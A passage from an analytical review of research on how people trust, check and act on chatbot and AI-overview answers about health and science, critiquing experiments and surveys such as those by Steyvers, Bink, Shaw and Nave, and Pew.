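| Scientists | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Scientists, with the model's edits | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| The model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Among readers who guessed the author, neither who wrote the abstract nor who they thought wrote it clearly affected trust. Abstracts they attributed to a model scored 0.44 and those they attributed to scientists scored 0.32, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

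Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI involvement raised trust, even in abstracts written entirely by the model. Their figures don't support this for the entirely model-written abstracts, where trust was only 0.03 points higher among readers who were told. They rely on one score being significantly above zero and the other not, which doesn't test whether the two scores differ. Disclosure may have helped with the other two kinds of abstract, where the increases were much larger. It may also affect other readers differently, because the readers in this study knew the field's norms and many strongly favoured disclosure. Most of the earlier research that Akpinar and colleagues review found that revealing AI involvement lowers trust.

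The researchers also didn't check whether the model's abstracts were accurate, so their results show whether authorship affected trust, but not whether readers trusted the better summaries more. Still, if people with doctorates in the field judge an abstract's origin by its style, lay readers probably have little besides style to judge by.

### When the wrong answers are plainly false

Readers do better when the errors are blatant and the subject is familiar. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a true and a false answer to each of 36 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each of 599 Americans then rated, from 1 to 5, the accuracy of answers to 18 of the questions, never seeing both the true and the false answer to the same question.

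True answers scored about 0.8 points higher than false ones. The average rating was 3.5 and half the answers were false, so true answers must have averaged roughly 3.9 and false ones 3.1. The gap was 0.72 points among people who strongly dislike uncertainty and 0.93 among those comfortable with it.

This is four times the gap in trust between Shekar and colleagues' accurate and inaccurate AI answers, though the two studies asked about slightly different things. The larger gap makes sense because Nahar and colleagues had the models write false answers on purpose, then used only those that two other models agreed did not match the truth. Many participants may also have known some of the facts already. Leaving the dose and length of a trial out of a summary is a subtler mistake, and most readers know nothing about the subject that would help them notice it.

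Participants were more satisfied with a false answer, even one that scored 3.1 for accuracy, than with no answer. Satisfaction averaged about 1.2 out of 5 when the system wrote only that it was unable to answer. When a system sometimes declined, participants rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. They were right, because half of the answers were false in every version of the experiment. A real chatbot that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer, but this experiment can't show whether people would learn to recognise that.

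### A model's confidence and its readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), participants estimated the percentage chance that a model's answer was right. Unlike ratings, which have no correct value, these estimates could be compared with whether the answers were right. The researchers could also compare them with the model's internal confidence, which chatbot users normally never see.

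A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to its chosen option, relative to the others, serves as its confidence. For trivia questions without options, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

In the first set of experiments, 122 people each saw 40 questions, along with a model's answer to each and its usual explanation. The multiple-choice questions covered ten subjects and went up to professional level. The table compares the models' confidence with the participants' confidence on calibration error and discrimination. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

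| | Answers right | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 10 points | 26 points | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 15 points | 29 points | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 14 points | 17 points | 78% | 59% |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two calibration errors the calibration gap, and the difference between the two discrimination scores the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap means that the models' internal probabilities helped to indicate which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers could learn very little of this from the explanations. GPT-3.5 could give an answer a probability of 46 per cent and then explain it as fluently as one it gave 95 per cent.

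Knowing something about the subject didn't seem to help. Participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right were no better calibrated than the others, and any advantage they had in discrimination was too small to be sure of. This measured what people thought they knew, though, so specialists might well have done better.

In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Confidence rose with each increase in length, but discrimination didn't improve. It was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. This is worrying because chatbots' answers to questions about research often run to several hundred words.

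Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. First, models are trained on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that this training also encourages overgeneralisation. Second, once a model has given an answer, it may go on to produce whatever text fits that answer best.

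They also caution that their results may not extend to long, open-ended answers. A quiz question has one right answer, but a summary of ten trials can be right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its size or whom it applies to. Readers would have to judge each claim separately, which is probably harder. However, discrimination scores were almost the same for trivia and professional-level questions, so poor discrimination isn't confined to medicine.

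### Too much trust or too little discrimination

Readers distinguish too little between right and wrong answers, and this fault is more consistent than overtrust, which depends on how often the chatbot happens to be right. Based on Steyvers and colleagues' results, a hypothetical reader who gave every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right would have calibration errors of 25, 30 and 17 points for the three models in the table. The real participants' errors were 26, 29 and 17. Their estimates did vary from answer to answer, but were about as badly calibrated as those of someone who ignored what the answers said.

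Whether a reader seems to trust a model too much depends partly on which questions are asked. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 63 per cent of the selected trivia questions right, but 85 per cent of the larger sample they came from. A reader who always put its chance of being right at 80 per cent would trust it too much on the selected questions and slightly too little on the larger sample. The choice of questions doesn't account for the trust people placed in PaLM 2, which also got only about half of the questions right in the full multiple-choice set.

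General suspicion would therefore be a poor remedy. If every participant had lowered each estimate by 20 points, their calibration would have improved a good deal, but they would have been no better at picking out the wrong answers, because their ranking of the answers would have stayed the same. Greater suspicion might also have led them to reject more good answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, and the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

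Readers who get better at telling right answers from wrong ones may still not answer more accurately themselves. Participants improved at this when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, but their own answers did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to correct it. Unlike the participants, a patient who doubts an answer can ask a pharmacist or doctor about it.

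## Experiments on the decisions people make with a chatbot's help

The argument from access and the argument from misplaced trust can both be right about the same chatbot. It may improve people's decisions overall and still harm those who get a wrong answer, because the overall effect depends on how often it is wrong:

net effect = (share of answers right × gain from a right answer) − (share of answers wrong × loss from a wrong answer)

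Researchers can leave the chatbot as it is or make it give wrong answers on purpose, and this choice determines which parts of the formula they can estimate. If they leave it alone, it makes errors at its natural rate, so comparing people with and without the chatbot measures its net effect. But a good chatbot makes few errors, and these tend to be on hard questions, which people also get wrong by themselves, so the harm it does is difficult to measure.

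If researchers plant errors in a chatbot's answers, they can compare people who got a wrong answer with people who got a right answer, or none, to the same question. This comparison isolates overreliance, but it can't show whether the chatbot is worth using, because the researchers chose the error rate.

### A wrong answer above the search results

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI overviews for three medical questions that Cochrane reviews have answered: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility (they don't), whether melatonin helps with jet lag (it does), and whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps with low back pain (it doesn't). Each of the 261 participants got one question and searched the web freely before answering yes or no.

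One group of 88 people saw ordinary search results. A second group of 81 also saw an AI overview, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from those results. If someone's search asked the medical question directly, hidden instructions made the overview give the wrong answer. The remaining 92 people had the same overview plus a chatbot that coached them in judging sources.

| | Answered correctly | Confidence (1 to 7) | Opened at least one result |
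|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search results | 65.9% | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| Wrong overview | 43.2% | 5.27 | 64.2% |
| Wrong overview and coaching | 52.2% | 5.08 | 42.4% |

The wrong overview lowered accuracy by 22.7 points, to below the level of a coin toss. People who had been misled felt about as sure as people who had not.

The harm from the wrong overview varied greatly by question. Only 9 of the 85 people who got the melatonin question answered it wrongly, although about two thirds of the 85 were in groups with the wrong overview. On the other two questions, the study's regression implies that about half of the people with plain results answered correctly, compared with a fifth to a quarter of those with the wrong overview alone.

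A possible reason is that more online results agree with a false claim that a treatment works than with a false claim that it doesn't. Across the whole study, results whose preview text said the treatment works were about twice as common as results that said it doesn't. When someone's first click was on a result that clearly said one or the other, 97 per cent of the time it said the treatment works. So the overview's errors about antioxidants and traction probably agreed with much of what people saw below them, while its error about melatonin probably did not. This is only a guess, since melatonin was the only treatment of the three that works.

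The 22.7-point loss is the effect of wrong overviews only, not the overall effect of AI overviews on people who search. No group saw accurate overviews, so the gain from them is unknown. If nine in ten overviews were right, an accurate one would need to raise people's accuracy by only 2.5 points to offset the loss from the wrong ones.

People who opened at least one search result were right 62.0 per cent of the time, against 40.0 per cent for those who opened none. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with, so this gap does not show that overviews mislead people by stopping them from clicking. The group with plain results also clicked most and had no wrong overview to mislead it. If clicking had made no difference within any group, this would have produced a gap of about 4 points, not 22. The rest of the gap could come from what people read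 or from the sort of people who read it, and only an experiment that required some people to open a result could separate these two explanations.

### Coaching people to check for themselves

The coaching chatbot, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, would not answer the medical question. It was instructed to ask people how they would judge a source and to teach them habits such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about it. It could not see their searches or the results. Nearly everyone in the group used it, for about three minutes on average, and most did so before searching.

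Bink and colleagues suggest that coaching may counteract a misleading overview. They also write that the coached group "matched baseline levels", meaning the accuracy of people with plain search results, but their own figures don't support this. The coached group was 13.7 points below the group with plain results and 9.0 points above the group with the overview alone, so it was closer to the overview group.

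The claim that coaching restored normal performance seems to rest on a significance test. The shortfall of 13.7 points had a p-value of 0.043, so a difference at least that large would appear about 4 times in 100 if the groups really performed alike. That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers had sensibly set a stricter one, 0.0125, to avoid false alarms when testing four hypotheses. A strict threshold makes real differences easier to miss, so failing to reach it is especially poor evidence that two groups are equal. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the shortfall of about zero to 28 points. To show that coaching restored normal performance, the researchers would have had to decide in advance the largest difference they could ignore, and then find an interval that stayed within it.

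It isn't clear that coaching helped. The published regression compares each group with plain search, but not the two overview groups with each other. By the same rough calculation, the effect of coaching was somewhere between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 24. Coaching may well have undone some of the harm from the overviews, but the study was too small to establish this.

One reason for the disappointing result is that coaching took up time that people might have spent reading. The study paid £1 for about seven minutes' work, and after three minutes of conversation most of the coached group opened no search results. Many had also wanted an answer, and one told the chatbot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others liked being made to think. A habit of checking sources might also help people over months, in ways that a single question could not measure.

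### Faster choices and unnoticed errors

Instructing a model to be wrong is artificial, because real chatbots make errors without being told to. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) instead let a model make its own mistakes, but included a question they knew it often got wrong.

In a spring 2023 experiment, 90 Americans imagined running a delivery business and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used GPT-3.5, which answered from its training and could not hold a conversation. After four routine pairs, participants saw one that included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. For this car, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats folded down.

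| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Right on routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right on the misleading pair | 93% | 47% |

People made each choice in half the time with the model, and they much preferred using it. It did little for accuracy on the routine pairs, where the difference of 3 points could easily be chance. People with a search engine were already right more than nine times in ten, so they had hardly any room to improve, while someone reading a difficult medical paper has much more to gain.

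Nobody spotted the model's error on the misleading pair. The model's response varied with the wording of the query, and all 51 people chose the car that their response favoured. The 24 who got accurate figures (47 per cent) were therefore right, and the 27 who got inaccurate ones were wrong. None of the 27 went back to check. They also gave no sign of suspicion afterwards, since people with the model rated their results as reliable as people with the search engine did.

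Most of those who made an error after a single query had pasted in the whole question. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate figures. Breaking the question into parts seems to have helped people avoid the error, though they did it from habit or for convenience, not because they doubted the model. A chatbot could make a similar error about research by giving a figure for the wrong outcome or the wrong group of patients, which wouldn't look false because it would be a real number from a real study.

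Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether marking doubtful numbers would help. They gave 120 people an older model, GPT-3, because it let the researchers see the probability it assigned to each number. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers with a probability of 50 per cent or less in red, and a third also saw the remaining numbers in green. On the misleading pair, 26 per cent of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent with red marks alone and 58 per cent with both colours.

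The coloured text worked by getting people to ask again. Among people who began by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 who saw coloured text sent a useful follow-up query on a routine pair, and 15 of 31 did so on the misleading pair. Only 2 of 19 who saw plain text did so on either pair.

These improvements are large, but the experiment's conditions favoured highlighting more than real life would. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the misleading pair, so red marks tended to appear where there was an error, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. A real chatbot can assign a high probability to a wrong number and repeat the mistake when asked again. Even with these advantages, more than four in ten people with highlighting still picked the wrong car.

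### Whether most people follow ChatGPT when it is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time, a figure that the news site Futurism reported in March 2026 in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* (Tangermann, 2026).

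In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, while 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

The 79.8 per cent covers only the occasions when people chose to consult the model. They did so on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed it on about 42 per cent of those puzzles. Even that figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of those who agreed with it would have been wrong anyway. People working alone got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, no doubt often by giving the same tempting answer. The best measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy, from 45.8 per cent for people working alone to 31.5 per cent for people whose chatbot had a wrong answer. This loss of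 14 points is serious, but it does not show that most people do whatever ChatGPT tells them.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments recorded people's answers but not how hard they had thought about them, so some of the people counted as surrendering may have considered the explanation and found it convincing.

The same puzzles came with right or wrong advice at random, so the results give both the gain and the loss in the formula. The table uses these values to show how often the chatbot would have to be right for people to do as well with it as without it, assuming they would use a more accurate chatbot in the same way.

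| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even accuracy of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

In the first experiment, a chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped people slightly. They got 51 per cent of the puzzles right instead of 46, which Futurism's account doesn't convey. The chatbot helped because the puzzles were hard, and people who would get most of the answers wrong anyway have more to gain from good advice than to lose from bad advice.

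Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People with access rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, and their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps people judge the chatbot's answers. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among people who got neither rewards nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

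The improvement looks less impressive when compared with how well the same people did alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points in the motivated group and 12 in the other group, compared with working alone. Each person did only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation reduced the harm. At the chatbot's error rate in the experiment, motivated people were no more accurate with it (63.3 per cent) than without it (64.2 per cent). A chatbot has to be more accurate to help people who are already good at a task.

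Participants also received the reward and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Feedback seems more likely to have improved discrimination, because it shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a supplement works will rarely get such feedback.

### Accurate chatbots and how long the benefit lasts

The best evidence that a chatbot can correct a false belief comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked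 with the model about an unrelated topic.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. In the first, 27 per cent of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. When the researchers contacted them again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not measurably faded. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would have been 12.7 points. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that the approach also works on much older beliefs.

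These results are important because many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy emotional needs and that evidence would hardly move them. They are less informative about ordinary chatbot answers, because Costello and colleagues told the model to "very effectively persuade" people, not to summarise the research. They also had no group in which the model argued for something false, so we can't tell how far people responded to the quality of the evidence and how far to skilful persuasion, which could also work for a false claim. The control group read nothing about their theory, so the experiments don't show that the chatbot did better than a good article would have.

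Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in a vaccination trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They asked 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to rate how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. None of the parents knew their child to have had the vaccine, and their average rating was 27 out of 100.

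One group got no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading their government's public health material, which was about 600 words long. Two more groups talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. It replied to one group in its usual style and to the other in a brief, chatty style. The researchers instructed it to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated.

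Sehgal and colleagues found that, compared with no message, the government material raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the chatty one by 0.33. After 45 days, the government material still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. The government material, a short, well-written page that was not tailored to individual parents, did at least as well as the chatbots. Without that comparison, the chatbots' immediate results would have looked like a clear success for AI.

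The result may even overstate the chatbots' effect. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents started the main survey but left before giving the main rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. If they left because the chatbot annoyed them, the parents who stayed were the more receptive ones. The researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically, but this can't fully correct the problem. On the other hand, the trial may have favoured the government material by keeping it on screen for three minutes, which is longer than many parents would spend on a leaflet at home. The lack of extra vaccinations is also weak evidence, because the survey had asked about vaccination over a year and parents had only 45 days to arrange it.

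Two differences may explain why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted for two months when the effect on intentions to vaccinate had gone by 45 days. The conspiracy conversations were probably longer, and they dealt with evidence that people had set out in their own words. The outcomes were also different. A belief can stay changed without further effort, but an intention to vaccinate can fade when people are busy, have second thoughts or perhaps have an unwilling teenager. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

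### Whether expertise protects people

People who know the subject should be better at rejecting wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians working in dermatology who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, the physicians answered alone and then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it uses. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

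The researchers let CORA make its own errors at its natural rate, and they knew what each physician thought beforehand. The design can therefore show both an overall change and cases of overreliance, but CORA made too few errors for precise estimates.

Physicians' accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA may not account for all of the gain, because the study had no comparison group that simply thought again or looked up the answer in a textbook.

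Physicians could have gained more from CORA. The published figures imply that it was right on about 87 per cent of the questions for which they are available, so physicians who adopted every answer would probably have done better than 82.6 per cent. In 61 decisions, physicians started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. In 17, they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong, and in another six they gave one up although CORA was right. Underreliance therefore lost them more correct answers than overreliance did, although a patient might suffer more from a doctor who is talked out of the right treatment than from one who was wrong from the start.

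Whether physicians changed their minds depended heavily on how they judged the cited passages.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the passages looked irrelevant, but they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues think that such passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the information needed to establish the answer.

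These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more inclined to find support for it. An experiment that randomly assigned good and bad citations would show whether the citations themselves persuade physicians.

None of these experiments gave the same questions to experts and lay people, so it is unknown whether, or how much, expertise protects people from being misled. But the physicians were trained to judge what they read, and they had to read every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, before deciding. If a passage on the right subject could still mislead them, it would probably mislead non-experts too.

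## Surveys, records of use and case reports

In the experiments, researchers chose the questions and decided who would have a chatbot. Outside the experiments, people decide for themselves whether to ask one, what to ask and what to do with the answer. Surveys and records of use show fairly well who asks and why. It is much harder to establish what people do next, because almost all the evidence comes from their own accounts, which are limited to what they remember and are willing to admit.

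### How many people ask, and what they ask about

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Forty-nine per cent used chatbots, 42 per cent used them to search for information and 20 per cent used them for medical advice. More people (60 per cent) read the AI summaries at the top of search results than used chatbots. Many people therefore probably encounter AI answers about research mainly through ordinary searches.

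Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked another 3,488 adults in June about eight reasons for using a chatbot for health, and 34 per cent gave at least one. The most common reasons were to get information quickly (28 per cent of all adults) and to work out what was causing symptoms (25 per cent). About a fifth wanted to learn about treatments, to understand a doctor's diagnosis or lab results, or to get information at little or no cost. Fifteen per cent used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor.

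The two surveys measured health use differently, so the difference between 20 per cent in February and 34 per cent in June doesn't mean that health use jumped in four months. In February, medical advice was one item in a general list of uses. In June there were eight questions about health, and a yes to any of them counted. Both surveys used a panel that Pew recruits from random addresses, which is much better than relying on volunteers. In June, 86 per cent of the panel members invited took part, but Kikuchi and colleagues put the response rate at 3 per cent once they count everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can make the sample match the population on age or education, but it can't fully correct for a difference that nobody measured, such as how much people like trying new things.

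OpenAI's figures are larger. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports the company's count of more than 40 million people worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health every day. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that health care accounts for more than 5 per cent of all messages. According to Healthcare Dive, three in five American adults in an OpenAI survey said they had used AI for health in the past three months, nearly twice the share who told Pew that they ever use a chatbot for it. Axios says the survey was of ChatGPT users, which would explain most of the gap. OpenAI also asked about AI tools in general, so some people may have counted the AI summaries in their search results.

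Health queries also include many that aren't about medicine. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance. Microsoft claims its products receive 50 million health queries a day, but Healthcare Dive notes that these include questions about where to find an open urgent care clinic.

The most detailed record of what people ask comes from *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft staff in the journal *Nature Health*. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot from January 2026, about 22 per cent of them from the United States. To protect privacy, a language model summarised each conversation, and the researchers worked only from the summaries. Another automated step sorted the conversations into 12 categories.

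Over 40 per cent of the conversations were requests for general information, most often about how a particular treatment, medicine or procedure works. In nearly one in five, users described their own symptoms, test results or conditions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think the true share of personal questions is higher, because their system classifies questions such as what side effects metformin, a diabetes drug, has as general information, even though the person asking may be taking it.

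Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' surgeries are closed. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. In those cases, the person affected by the answer may never see it or have a chance to doubt it.

None of the 12 categories covers questions about what studies have found. The closest, "research and academic support", includes literature reviews and exam preparation, which are mostly tasks for students and professionals. The records therefore can't show how many people want a synthesis of research. But a good answer to "does this drug work?" has to be based on such a synthesis, even if the user doesn't mention research.

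Fewer surveys cover science in general or countries outside the United States. Researchers questioned online panels in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in 2023 and 2024. The share of people who used ChatGPT to look for information about science rose from 9 to 19 per cent, mainly because more people were using ChatGPT in general. These users rated their satisfaction with what they found at 4 out of 5. Their trust in such systems averaged 4.0 out of 5 in Taiwan, the highest of the seven countries, and 3.2 in Denmark, the lowest. But on three questions about how reliable AI answers are, the Danish users scored highest, with an average of 2.3 right, and the Taiwanese users lowest, with 1.2. The survey included few of these users in each country, all from volunteer panels, so the contrast between the two countries is suggestive at best.

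### Whether people with the least access gain the most

The argument from access implies that chatbots should most help people whom existing sources serve badly. Some supporters also expect chatbots to narrow the gap in knowledge between people with and without education, money or a doctor. Whether the gap narrows depends on who uses chatbots and how much each user gains. The table combines the two Pew surveys from 2026.

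| Household income | Use chatbots at all (February) | Use chatbots for health (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 41% | 28% |
| Middle | 49% | 33% |
| Upper | 66% | 48% |

Education shows a similar pattern. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44 per cent of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23 per cent of people with no more than a high school education. If everyone who uses a chatbot for health learns something from it, both groups will be better informed. But for the groups to gain equally on average, each user in the less educated group would have to learn about 1.9 times as much as each graduate user. If they learn less than that, chatbots will widen the gap in knowledge between them.

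People of different backgrounds may learn different amounts from asking chatbots about research, but no survey has measured this. Karell and colleagues (2024) found that people with less education learned the most from AI-written summaries of historical events. In Google's experiment, simpler text tended to help more on questions that few people could answer from the original.

The income gap seems to come mostly from differences in who uses chatbots at all. Health use is about 68 per cent as common as chatbot use among people with lower incomes and 73 per cent as common among those with upper incomes (the second column of the table divided by the first). The figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but poorer people who use chatbots seem about as likely as richer ones to ask about health. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users of all incomes gave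 lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. Lessons in using chatbots might therefore narrow the gap less than one would expect.

The seven-country survey similarly found that people who used ChatGPT for science came across science news more often than people who did not use it. In 2024, at least, ChatGPT seems to have been an extra source for people who already followed science, and to have reached few others.

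The evidence on access to doctors is more favourable to chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey, uninsured people were modestly more likely than insured people to get health information from chatbots, even after the researchers accounted for age, income and other factors. HealthDay (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, a quarter of whom used AI for health information. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 27 per cent said that they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14 per cent that they could not. The 14 per cent is only a few per cent of all adults, but still millions of people. Over half of the users said they used AI before or after seeing a doctor.

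OpenAI reports that ChatGPT receives more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. This total doesn't show whether people there use ChatGPT more than other Americans do. That would require comparing the number of messages per resident in these places with the number in the rest of the country.

A correct answer is worth more to someone who can't see a doctor, but a wrong one may also do that person more harm, because no doctor will correct it later. Surveys of use can't show which effect is larger, so they can't show whether people with greater need benefit more.

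### What people do with the answers

Most people who use chatbots for health don't claim to trust them very much. Healthcare Dive reports that in Pew's October survey, 18 per cent of users rated the information as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called it very convenient. Among people who got information from health care providers, 65 per cent rated it as highly accurate, as did 48 per cent of those who used major health websites. In the June survey, 95 per cent of chatbot users found the information at least somewhat helpful. These findings are compatible because an answer that is partly wrong can still help a patient think of the right question for a doctor.

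The surveys did not measure how accurate the answers were or whether people acted on them, so low ratings for accuracy don't show that the public is suitably cautious. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that one in seven patients avoided a clinical visit after using AI. This is closer to a measure of reliance, but it doesn't separate people who were rightly reassured about a cold from those who ignored a warning sign.

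Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked people directly whether they checked and followed what chatbots told them. Of the 297 people surveyed through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of those 63 said they cross-checked what they were told, and 30 said they followed the advice. Because the sample is small, the true rates among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 30 per cent for checking and 36 to 60 per cent for following.

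Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Yun and Bickmore see the lower rate of following as a sign of caution. The lower rate of checking may also reflect caution, since people have little reason to check advice they have decided to ignore. The worrying group is people who followed the advice without checking it. Their exact number can't be worked out from the published totals, but it must have been at least 18 of the 30, even if everyone who checked the advice also followed it.

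Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, reported what looks like far more checking. In May 2025 they surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Fourteen always verified answers, 947 did so some but not all of the time, and 39 never did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic.

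The 94.7 per cent includes everyone between "never" and "always", so it covers people who check two of every 100 answers as well as people who check 98. The survey also counted talking to a friend or relative as verification. Yun and Bickmore's 19 per cent is compatible with Warren's figure because someone who checks the occasional answer would count as a verifier in Warren's survey and might well report no cross-checking of health information in Yun and Bickmore's.

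Warren and colleagues also found that 81 per cent of users reported coming across inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, with 27 per cent saying this happened "rarely" and 53 per cent at least "sometimes". These figures include only the errors that people noticed. Someone who never checks answers may report no mistakes, even if a careful user of the same chatbot reports many. The 81 per cent figure is therefore not an error rate for chatbots, and a fall in it could mean either that answers had improved or that people had stopped checking them.

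People may check less often than they report. Checking sounds responsible, so some people will exaggerate how often they do it. They also remember the times a check exposed a mistake more easily than the many times they didn't check. People use words such as "often" differently, and may count a glance at a list of links as reviewing the sources. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the people who got a misleading overview without coaching opened no search results.

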